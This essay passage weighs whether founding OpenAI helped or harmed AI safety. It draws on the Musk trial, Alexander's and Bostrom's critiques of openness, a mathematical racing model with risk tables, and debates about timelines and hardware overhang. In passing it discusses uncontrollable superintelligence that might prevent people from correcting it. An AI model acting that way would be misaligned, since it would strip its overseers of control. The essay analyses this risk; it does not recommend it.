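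Musk gave his version of this argument under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his suit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in Oakland, California. He told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 and that "there was no counterbalance," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

Musk traced his distrust to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk's conclusion that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit."

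This is one man's account of a private quarrel, given in support of his own lawsuit more than a decade after OpenAI's launch. The emails are better evidence. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship," and that they too worried Hassabis might create one.

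But they wrote this to explain why Musk should not control OpenAI either. *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes their argument that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports their warning that the terms under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk acknowledged at the trial that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his explanation that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla. OpenAI replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority.

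OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was beating Google. Musk also argued that humanity would survive AI only if nobody seeking a profit could control it, but later acknowledged that his AI company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). This makes Musk an unconvincing advocate for the principle that no one should control advanced AI alone, but the principle does not depend on him. Brockman and Sutskever applied it to Musk, their own chairman, when they badly needed his money, which is fairly good evidence that they meant it.

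On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide why the founders had started OpenAI, let alone whether a Google monopoly would have been dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the verdict as essentially a technicality, and Musk said he would appeal.

### The defense inside the AI-risk community

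Some people who worried about AI risk shared the founders' fear. In *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

The fullest version of the defense is in the comments on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The commenter was apparently the startup employee who had doubted that the models of 2017 could lead to superintelligence. This person thought AI would be more dangerous if one organization or world power had a monopoly on it than if several had it, and that OpenAI made Google less likely to gain an unstoppable lead and use it to dominate everyone else. The commenter wrote that OpenAI was meant to reduce the danger from companies and governments "doing what humans often do when given absurd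 amounts of power," and was never meant to solve alignment.

The commenter had some reservations about OpenAI as a remedy. It was in the same small part of California as much of the leading research and answered to the same government, so it did little to reduce the chance that the United States would hold the monopoly. The commenter would have preferred it to be based in Canada, Sweden, Japan or Australia, or to be a federation with branches in several peaceful democracies.

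A counterweight to Google doesn't have to publish its research, but OpenAI's founders had linked the two ideas, and so did the readers of Hoffman's essay. One of them, who was torn on the question, listed arguments for openness:

- Outsiders can find bugs and logical mistakes in a design they can see.
- Openness may prevent an arms race. People who suspect a secret project will start their own, and may try to sabotage or steal from the first.
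- Openness makes it likelier that several powerful AIs will exist. If each has only some chance of sharing human aims, it may be safer not to stake everything on one.
- If a race is coming anyway, every competitor should have the best methods of controlling AI, and those methods may work only with the technology they were built for.
- A project that works in the open shows that it isn't planning to impose its own values on the future.

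The argument for several AIs is the most relevant to a monopoly. If each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, the chance of having no aligned AI is 50% with one AI but about 0.1% with ten independent ones. These figures are invented, and having more AIs helps only if the aligned ones can restrain the others.

Another reader doubted that they could, because conflicts among many powers had historically been the most destructive. The reader added that if the technology were given away, every country would need at least that much, so any country with a computer science department might enter a conflict. Someone replied that those countries could also build something to protect themselves if another country lost control of its AI.

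The participants then debated whether AI would favor attack or defense. One expected AI to be good at spotting preparations for an attack. Another replied that a defender has to watch every direction an attacker might choose, so countries would rely on the threat of retaliation and end up with a great many offensive weapons. A third listed advantages for both sides and leaned, without confidence, toward thinking that AI would favor attack. The question matters to the case for OpenAI as a counterweight because a balance of power is much less attractive if whoever strikes first wins.

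### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander attacked the case for openness six days after OpenAI's launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He was responding partly to an interview Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy, in which Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that many AIs would probably restrain an occasional bad actor, just as good people collectively restrain bad ones. He added that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than anything else and went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

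Alexander thought this assumed that somebody could use a superintelligence, when the main danger was that nobody could control it. He replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers. Dr. Good understands the danger and will test an AI for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins if the two are evenly matched, because skipping the tests is faster, so the hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

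By this reasoning, sharing is a good policy only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. In that case, many people would have AIs of similar ability, and it would matter who owned them. If AI instead went quickly from the level of a cow to far beyond people, there would be very little time in which anyone "had" an AI. Poor control would make that much worse. Google can fix Google Maps when it gives dangerous directions, but a superintelligence might prevent people from fixing it.

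Alexander also doubted that a monopoly was as frightening as the founders thought. Microsoft once dominated computing with Windows, but competitors overtook it. Governments can also regulate or break up a company that becomes too powerful. A company could escape this only with an AI able to defeat the American military before anyone noticed, which would require the same kind of sudden leap that makes publishing research so dangerous. He thought that even if Google took over the world, Page might be no worse than many existing rulers, and that this would be not nearly as bad as human extinction.

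Alexander's argument is strong against giving away the designs of a dangerous AI, but weaker against founding a rival to Google. Rule by one company might be nearly as bad as extinction if it were cruel and nobody could ever end it. His comparison also assumes that Google would have been at least as careful as anyone else. If Page really was content for AI to replace people, as Musk testified, Google's owners were closer to Alexander's Dr. Amoral, and a Google monopoly would have threatened human survival too. But Hassabis ran DeepMind, and Musk's story about Page is weak evidence of how DeepMind's researchers would have behaved.

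Alexander pointed out that the United States had mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, "aside from poor Hiroshima and Nagasaki." A participant in a later forum discussion drew the opposite lesson, noting that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war was when one country had a monopoly on them.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander by calling for open-source AI and public opposition to large, secret AI projects. Hibbard first considered the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. If those are very large, a careless person who downloads the design can't run it, and Alexander's Dr. Amoral needs a data center as well as the code. That makes publication safer but less useful against a monopoly, because only rich organizations can do much with the design. The enormous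 cost of training later models suggests that Alexander overestimated both the danger from lone amateurs and how much openness could help them.

OpenAI's founders came to accept much of Alexander's reasoning. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Sutskever conceded that if AI took off suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, "opensourcing everything" would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science," though he thought sharing was the right short-term strategy for recruiting.

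The founding statement may have allowed for this at first. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quotes the promise to spread AI broadly with the word "safely", which is missing from the version on OpenAI's website. Alexander quoted the promise without that word five days later, so OpenAI may have dropped it within the first week.

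### Bostrom's two problems

Bostrom, the philosopher whose warnings had influenced Musk, examined openness more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He separated the *control problem*, his name for alignment, from the *political problem* of getting whoever controls advanced AI to use it for the common good. A policy can help with one problem and make the other worse. The founders' fear of Google was about the political problem, while Hoffman's argument was about the control problem.

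Bostrom thought openness would probably leave developers closer together near the end of the race, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computers and data. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six more months once everything else works. A developer with a long lead can take those six months, but in a close race, doing so may let a less careful developer get ahead. The same problem arises if precautions make an AI slower. Only a developer that was far ahead could use an AI that ran a hundred times slower than its unsafe competitors.

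On the political problem, Bostrom partly agreed with the founders. He quoted Musk's remark to Levy that if everyone had AI, no small set of people could have "AI superpower," and accepted that openness made it less likely that one developer would monopolize the benefits. But this might not hold if computing power had built up faster than developers had used it, which is known as a hardware overhang. A single new idea could then be enough to produce superintelligence. Because everything else would already be published, a small group could supply that idea and take control, so openness would make it more likely that a few people would seize power.

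Many AI powers might also be unable to agree on anything important. Bostrom imagined a technology that makes it cheap to design a destructive microorganism and very expensive to defend against one. With many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it. He thought fewer actors could coordinate more easily, and that the political effects of closer competition were probably bad for human survival overall.

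He was also skeptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. And if developers all build on the same published code, their AIs may have the same flaw. The calculation with ten AIs assumed that each had an independent chance of being aligned. If they instead all succeed or fail together, the chance that none is aligned goes back to 50%.

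Bostrom still saw advantages in openness. Outsiders might be less prone than a laboratory's own staff to fool themselves about safety, and a firm commitment to share the benefits could make rivals less desperate to win. But he noted that a laboratory that keeps the option of closing later has made no such commitment. That is a serious problem for Sutskever's plan, which would give up openness just when a monopoly became possible. OpenAI could still have counterbalanced Google by competing with it, but its early publications could not guarantee that the public would share in AGI.

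### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI's launch, presents a mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

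Skill mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a reckless team can beat a more skillful one when *µ* is small. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an additional risk *ε* of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the cost, and that gives

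*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. A lone team has no reason to sacrifice safety because it has no competitor, so its risk is zero.

| Number of teams | Risk if *e* = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
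| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team then has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks, while cutting corners helps it as much as before. At maximum enmity, the second team adds by far the most risk, which quantifies Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI. But if four teams would have existed without OpenAI, adding it as a fifth would raise the risk by only 5 percentage points.

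Enmity matters just as much. When it is 0.5, two teams are as safe as one. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared that a rival's victory would lead to a dictatorship, and people who expect that have an enmity close to 1. The belief that made a counterweight seem necessary would therefore also make a race with that counterweight more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which gives some support to OpenAI's early talk of collaboration.

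What the teams know about one another also changes the result. The next table uses their formulas with *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

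An extra team never lowers the risk if the teams know nobody's capability or everybody's. It can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness in deciding who wins. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This exception does not help justify a second laboratory, because a lone team has no rival to push it into taking chances.

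The table's results are also mixed on whether openness makes a race safer. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, because a team that sees it is well ahead can be careful and still win.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, cutting the lead from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the risk from 20% to 80%. So OpenAI would have done little harm while it was far behind DeepMind and much more once it caught up.

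These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that one team wins outright and that any team can make its AI completely safe if it chooses, which biases the results in favor of a monopoly. It also counts a safe AI as a success no matter who owns it, so a world ruled by Google would count as a good outcome. The model can therefore show how much risk a competitor to Google might add, but it leaves out any benefit the competitor might bring by preventing Google from controlling advanced AI alone.

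### Whether there was cooperation to lose

Yudkowsky charged that OpenAI had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation, but defenders have doubted that there was much to destroy. In a forum discussion of his remarks in October 2021, one participant thought cooperation would have had poor prospects between 2015 and 2021 even without OpenAI. Another observed that countries barely manage to cooperate over nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and expected cooperation on AI to be harder because AI was cheap to develop, moved quickly and offered a large advantage to whoever was ahead. AI has since become expensive to develop, which limits the number of competitors and should make agreement somewhat easier. A third participant had long thought the race was out of control, with nobody even knowing who all the competitors were.

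Alexander's essay contains better evidence for this view, because he wrote it within days of the launch and had no wish to excuse OpenAI. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was already heating up, with several teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation," a gamble by worried people who could not otherwise keep pace and still leave time for safety. If he was right, the founders were reacting to a breakdown of cooperation that had already begun. But his impressions came from unnamed people and don't show how DeepMind would have behaved with a clear lead.

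The most careful critic in the 2021 discussion argued that OpenAI had turned one leading laboratory into two, and that two are much harder to coordinate than one. This argument didn't depend on earlier relations having been warm. The critic also said that OpenAI had encouraged researchers to think they should publish everything, and had shown other companies how to build large language models and that they might be profitable. In 2017, a reader of Hoffman's essay had similarly argued that fewer serious competitors would have a better chance of negotiating a settlement, or at least of keeping a cautious standoff.

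The critic also conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared before AGI was close, so going from one laboratory to two was less harmful than it sounded. The critic allowed that founding OpenAI might not have been bad if a race was inevitable, and thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

Someone else in the discussion defended publication as a way to build trust. If a laboratory knows its rivals will publish, it knows roughly how far ahead they are and can catch up within months, so it can spend more time on alignment. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia similarly depended on each side being able to check what the other was doing. The critic replied that leading laboratories could share information privately, without helping new ones join the race. The defender answered that trust takes years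 to build and that competitors won't suddenly start sharing when AGI is close. Both points are sensible, but the critic's is a better guide to what OpenAI should have done, because under an arms treaty each side learns what weapons the other has without everyone getting the plans.

Defenders who say that rivals would have appeared anyway weaken the case for OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, because nobody then needed to found OpenAI to prevent a monopoly. If Google would otherwise have faced no serious competition, OpenAI may have prevented a monopoly, but it also started a race that might never have happened. A defender can still argue that competition was likely but not certain, and that founding OpenAI reduced the chance of a monopoly. The defender must then weigh that benefit against the reduced chance that DeepMind would have had time to be careful.

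### Four laboratories and a call to slow down

By 2026 Google's main American rivals in advanced AI were OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Seven former OpenAI leaders had founded Anthropic, and Musk had founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI's board. Without OpenAI, Google would not have faced these rivals, though it might have faced other strong ones. The founders' prediction that a new laboratory could break Google's dominance has held up well.

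The hope of spreading power widely has not been fulfilled. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depended on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries." OpenAI was worth $852 billion by then and, like Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was preparing to go public. A few companies can check one another's power over customers and governments better than a monopolist would check its own, but they may do nothing about a danger they all share.

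In September 2026, those companies at least acknowledged such a danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives." A few days later, on September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

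This is the best evidence so far that competition had not made cooperation impossible. Musk and Altman had faced each other in court that spring and still agreed in public on the most important question in their industry. In the racing model's terms, rivals with considerable enmity said they would prefer a safer race.

But saying so requires little of a company, and race dynamics still discourage any company from slowing down alone. By early December the four had not made a binding agreement. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and President Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns.

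The critic in 2021 had expected this difficulty. A single leading laboratory could have slowed down if its owners chose to, whereas four have to trust or verify one another and persuade any close competitors to slow down too. The founders would answer that nobody could have made Google slow down if it had been alone and unwilling.

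## The argument that the race was coming anyway

Many people who worry about AI risk think that companies would have raced to build AGI even if OpenAI had never existed. If they are right, OpenAI's founders may have done little harm by joining the race. But people can mean different things when they call the race inevitable, and some of those claims would not excuse the founders.

Nearly everyone accepts that somebody would have built systems like ChatGPT eventually. The people trying to avoid a race in the early 2010s were a small group. One reader of Scott Alexander's blog pointed out that the group had never included Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities, and recalled a very knowledgeable doctoral student who, as late as 2022, asked what alignment was. But even if somebody would have built such systems eventually, that does not justify building them sooner.

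A defender of the founding also has to claim either that others would have built such systems almost as soon without OpenAI, or that OpenAI brought the date forward but this was no worse for safety, and perhaps better.

### Computing power and ideas

Andrew Critch had spent about 12 years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction when he published *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), in which he judged OpenAI favorably. One commenter responded with two deliberately extreme models of what determines when AGI arrives.

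In the compute model, the date AGI arrives depends only on when computing power becomes cheap enough, so no laboratory can change it. OpenAI's capabilities research is then entirely good, because it produces GPT-3 and GPT-4 sooner than anyone else would have. This gives researchers something to study and the public a warning, without bringing AGI any sooner.

In the insight model, the date depends on how quickly people work through a series of discoveries, not on the price of computing power. Anyone who makes one discovery early brings all the later ones forward too. The commenter's examples included RLHF and the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI took both steps, and by showing what language models could do, it prompted other people to look for the next one.

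Suppose, using invented dates, that without OpenAI something like ChatGPT would have appeared in 2027 and AGI in 2035, and that OpenAI moved ChatGPT up to 2022. If the compute model is right, AGI still comes in 2035, and people have 13 years to prepare after seeing ChatGPT instead of eight. If the insight model is right, AGI also comes five years earlier, in 2030, and people still have eight years to prepare after seeing ChatGPT. Two people can therefore agree about how much earlier ChatGPT came and disagree about whether that was harmful.

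The commenter considered both models false, since a laboratory can make up for a weak algorithm with more computing power, or the reverse. But the commenter thought the insight model was closer to reality, and so tentatively concluded that OpenAI had been mostly harmful. On that view, OpenAI deserves no credit for alerting the world to AI, because somebody was going to release a system like ChatGPT at about the same distance from AGI, and because OpenAI had helped create the danger it was drawing attention to.

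### Estimates of how early ChatGPT came

The same commenter guessed that OpenAI had produced ChatGPT three to seven years before anyone else would have. The commenter thought that few organizations could have scaled up GPT-2 or invested in RLHF, and that fewer would have tried, but called the estimate "just my eyeballing" and asked for better ones. Counting from November 2022, the estimate implies that without OpenAI the first ChatGPT-like system would have appeared between late 2025 and late 2029. Someone who accepts the upper half of that range has to believe that, without OpenAI, there might still be no such system in December 2026.

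Someone else in the discussion thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own systems. The two guesses compare the real world with different alternatives, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The estimates by Christiano and Greenblatt also compare it with different alternatives.

| What the estimate removes | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
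| OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and invest in RLHF | delay to a system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | wait for releases by Google and others | about 6 months |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | delay to AGI (Christiano) | 1 to 4 weeks |
| OpenAI staff with effective-altruist motives | delay to AGI (Greenblatt) | 6 months to 3 years |

Only the estimate of three to seven years comes close to describing a world without OpenAI. By late 2022, Google's engineers had been reading OpenAI's papers for years, so Google's position then is a poor guide to where it would have been if OpenAI had never existed. But even this estimate removes OpenAI's decisions without accounting for what its researchers would have done elsewhere. Amodei worked at Google Brain before he led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If he had stayed, he might have persuaded Google to scale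 up language models in the same way, perhaps a year or two later.

It is also an estimate of how much later ChatGPT would have come, which equals the delay to AGI only if the insight model is exactly right. If half of the advance also applied to AGI, then AGI would come a year and a half to three and a half years sooner than it otherwise would have.

Estimates based on investment come out lower. One argument made against Christiano in the exchange over *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was that products such as ChatGPT might account for $50 billion to $125 billion of investment, a quarter of the $200 billion to $500 billion that Habryka thought the world was spending on AI. Christiano had guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by a week or two. If the effect grows in proportion, a 25% rise would bring it forward by one to six months. But this leaves out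 whatever OpenAI contributed by finding a method worth investing in.

### Google's record before ChatGPT

Google supplied the most important idea behind OpenAI's language models. In 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model weigh each word in a passage against all the others and runs efficiently on many chips. The T in GPT stands for "transformer." Google also built the chatbots Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, but did not offer either to the public as a product.

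In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* noted that PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world at some point and that Google had not released it, but did not expect such restraint to last. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and opened it to users in March 2023, so the guess of six months was, if anything, too long.

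Google was hurrying because of ChatGPT, however, so its speed doesn't show that it would have chosen to move that fast without OpenAI. Critics can point out that it had kept its chatbots unreleased for years. One of them imagined that without OpenAI, DeepMind might have worked "quietly and slowly" toward AGI and fully understood the danger before there was much public excitement or commercial pressure. That is possible, but Google was much less cautious about research than about products, and it kept building larger models throughout those years. Without OpenAI, it might have continued to do so while hardly anyone outside the company knew how capable the models were.

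Defenders have more trouble with GPT-3, because OpenAI made it more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 when few people saw the point. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had been one of the few to argue that simply making models larger might lead to general intelligence. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) recalled that the GPT-3 paper came out to "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training such a model for moderate gains on tests.

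In August 2020, when hardly anyone knew how this bet would turn out, a participant in the LessWrong discussion that Shimi had started doubted that the field would slow down for long if OpenAI changed direction. The participant argued that larger models plainly worked better and that other companies were already building them for ordinary commercial reasons. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had apparently trained one with 17 billion mainly to test some software. OpenAI was unusual only in believing that scale was the key to intelligence, so it made one huge leap while others advanced a paper at a time. The participant estimated the difference at a few years at most, and thought it better for OpenAI to get there in 2024 than for someone else to get there in 2026.

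The reply was that a few years could decide who built AGI first, and might be a large part of the time left before it was built. Companies also do not always do what is obviously profitable. AlexNet, the 2012 program that won researchers over to neural networks for image recognition, used methods that many firms could have afforded to try years or even decades earlier. Nobody tried until the necessary computing power cost about $1,000. 86 days after OpenAI published GPT-3, nobody had announced a new model of the same kind even as large as Microsoft's smaller one.

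The two models that the doubter cited can be used for a rough check. Nvidia announced its model in August 2019 and Microsoft in February 2020, so the largest models outside OpenAI had about doubled in size in six months. Getting from 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion takes 3.4 doublings. At that pace, someone else would have reached GPT-3's size in the autumn of 2021, about 16 months after OpenAI did.

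Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both came after GPT-2, so the calculation estimates the delay if OpenAI had stopped in 2019, rather than if it had never existed. Building a chatbot that the public wants also takes more than a large model. Still, a delay of one or two years in scaling is easier to believe than a delay of seven. RLHF was also slow to spread beyond people connected with OpenAI, so a total delay of roughly two to four years for ChatGPT seems reasonable. That is too long to support the claim that others would have built it almost as soon.

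### How much of the progress came from computing power

The compute model does not explain well why Google failed to lead throughout, since Google had more computing power than OpenAI even after Microsoft began to back OpenAI. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts Google's AI chip capacity at almost as much as Microsoft's and Amazon's combined, yet it names OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and accuses Google of squandering its opportunities. Since Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, both of the companies it names descend from OpenAI's launch in 2015.

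But the insight model does not fit well either. The idea behind GPT-3 was largely to use far more computing power, which would not have helped if chips had been too expensive. Since GPT-2, developers have enormously increased computing power and training data while also improving their algorithms. It is hard to separate the effects of these changes because many of the algorithmic improvements are valuable only in large models. The transformer, for example, made it worthwhile to spend sums on training that would have been wasted on earlier designs.

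Recent changes have blurred the distinction further. One researcher has argued that each improvement in AI now needs exponentially more computing power, and that growth in the amount used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has stalled. Developers have turned to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and to letting models think for longer before they answer. Both methods take a lot of computing power, but someone first had to discover that they worked. OpenAI used both in o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later.

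DeepSeek's speed supports a moderate version of the inevitability defense. Once one company has shown that a method works, others can follow within months, so the field no longer depends much on any particular laboratory. But fast copying also makes the first demonstration more important. If rivals might otherwise have taken years to try the method, the laboratory that goes first has a large effect on when the technology arrives.

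### Hardware overhang

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that a delay would have been dangerous. In OpenAI's early days, its staff often made this argument by citing hardware overhang, the build-up of unused computing power that Bostrom had also considered. If developers wait, the first one to discover that large models work can immediately buy an enormous amount of computing power, and AI may improve too suddenly for anyone to react. Starting early uses up the spare computing power, so further growth has to wait for new chips and data centers.

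Suppose the largest AI project costs $5 million when a company could spend $5 billion. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as it was in 2023, the thousandfold increase takes nearly five years, and people can study the models at each stage. If developers instead keep projects small until somebody finds the right method, the same increase might happen in a single project.

A participant in the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's remarks applied this to OpenAI. DeepMind had much greater resources, so if it had released GPT-3 instead, and if making language models larger was enough to reach AGI, people would have had less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it. In a later version of the argument, based partly on what Altman and OpenAI have written, nobody discovers the potential of language models for another five years. The first serious attempt might then go all the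 way to AGI, with no public discussion and little work on alignment.

One objection, raised in Shimi's 2020 discussion, is that spending heavily early on makes later progress smoother only if progress slows down before AGI. If OpenAI reached AGI during its own acceleration, the spending would only have made the sudden jump happen sooner.

The supply of chips is also not fixed, and OpenAI's success gave investors much of their reason to pay for more. By starting early, OpenAI helped use up the spare hardware of 2020, but it then helped set off a construction boom that may leave the developers of AGI with more computing power than they would otherwise have had. The argument was stronger in 2017, when nobody could count on a boom, than it looks in hindsight.

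### Whether people gained useful time

In another defense, a participant in the discussion of Critch's post argued that most alignment research done before language models would have turned out to be a dead end. Earlier writers had assumed that an AGI would resemble a computer program relentlessly pursuing a goal. Language models learn from human writing and can often work out what a person means, so they made some of the old arguments look wrong and suggested new approaches. If researchers needed such models to make progress, the few years that OpenAI used up would have been worth very little to them.

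The commenter who had proposed the two models said that the years that count are those between when people can make real technical progress and when AGI arrives. By developing language models early, OpenAI may have made AGI arrive sooner but moved the start of that period forward by even more, making the period longer. The participant agreed that this was exactly the argument.

This defense works only if OpenAI lengthened the time between language models and AGI. The commenter doubted that it had, arguing that language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the rest of the work, so AGI would follow after a roughly predictable interval whenever they appeared. If this view, which is the insight model again, is right, the defense fails.

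However, Christiano's concession that the follow-ups to RLHF were disappointing gives the argument some support, because it suggests that the useful period began only with models stronger than GPT-3. MIRI's years of theoretical work before then had not produced a method that AI companies could use. Another participant in Critch's discussion objected that safety researchers could already use the later versions of GPT-3 before ChatGPT, and had not changed their work much since its release. This is a good argument against releasing ChatGPT, but it doesn't count against founding OpenAI, which also made GPT-3.

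In an argument on the same forum in early 2023, someone said the best reason to accelerate was that it "forces you to touch reality instead of theorizing." The reason is sound within limits, but it has no natural stopping point. Systems closer to AGI will always be more informative to study than weaker ones, so a laboratory could use the same reason to justify every step up to the last. Some others in the argument said this kind of reasoning worried them more than safety research accidentally advancing capabilities.

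Critch put more weight on OpenAI's effect on public discussion. He thought OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction overall, mainly by releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible, which let people discuss AI in concrete terms. A supporter called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of AI risk since Yudkowsky's early essays. Before ChatGPT, many people had expected the public to take AGI seriously only when it was too late to respond.

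In a private conversation, someone replied that a good effect of ChatGPT counts in OpenAI's favor only if it would not have happened otherwise. They argued that without ChatGPT, race dynamics would have been weaker and progress slower, and some later product would have frightened the public with just as much time left before AGI. The person who relayed this reply thought it raised the right question but was not sure of the answer. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months of one another, and the shock made people pay attention. If companies had released slightly better systems year after year, people might have become used to them.

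ChatGPT also attracted a great deal of money, most of it for making AI more powerful. Its defenders answered that the money would have come whenever AI became good enough, and that it was better for this to happen while there was still time to control the results. By December 2026 the public, legislators and the heads of the largest laboratories were all discussing the danger openly, which few people expected in 2015. So far, though, the early warning has done much more to raise concern about AI than to restrain its development.

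### Christiano's accounting

Christiano made the most careful attempt to weigh these considerations in a comment in August 2022, a year and a half after he left OpenAI. Jacob Hilton had listed mistaken impressions of the company, including that its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction. A reader asked why they would build the technology that caused the risk if they took it seriously.

According to Christiano, many people at OpenAI thought that hardware and other laboratories' research mostly determined when dangerous AI would arrive, and that who built it and how mattered far more than when. They tended to worry less than he did about alignment and more about conflict between countries. Above all, they expected very little useful alignment research so far ahead of AGI, even if AI progress slowed down.

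He did not share their conclusion. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully shortened timelines and that this was "a significant cost" that it had not properly considered. Employees concerned about safety had objected to several of the decisions that sped up AI development, and he linked these disputes to many departures from OpenAI, though not directly to his own. He thought the company's staff were also driven by wanting to do something important and to enjoy the benefits of AI soon, and that they cared less than he did about future generations.

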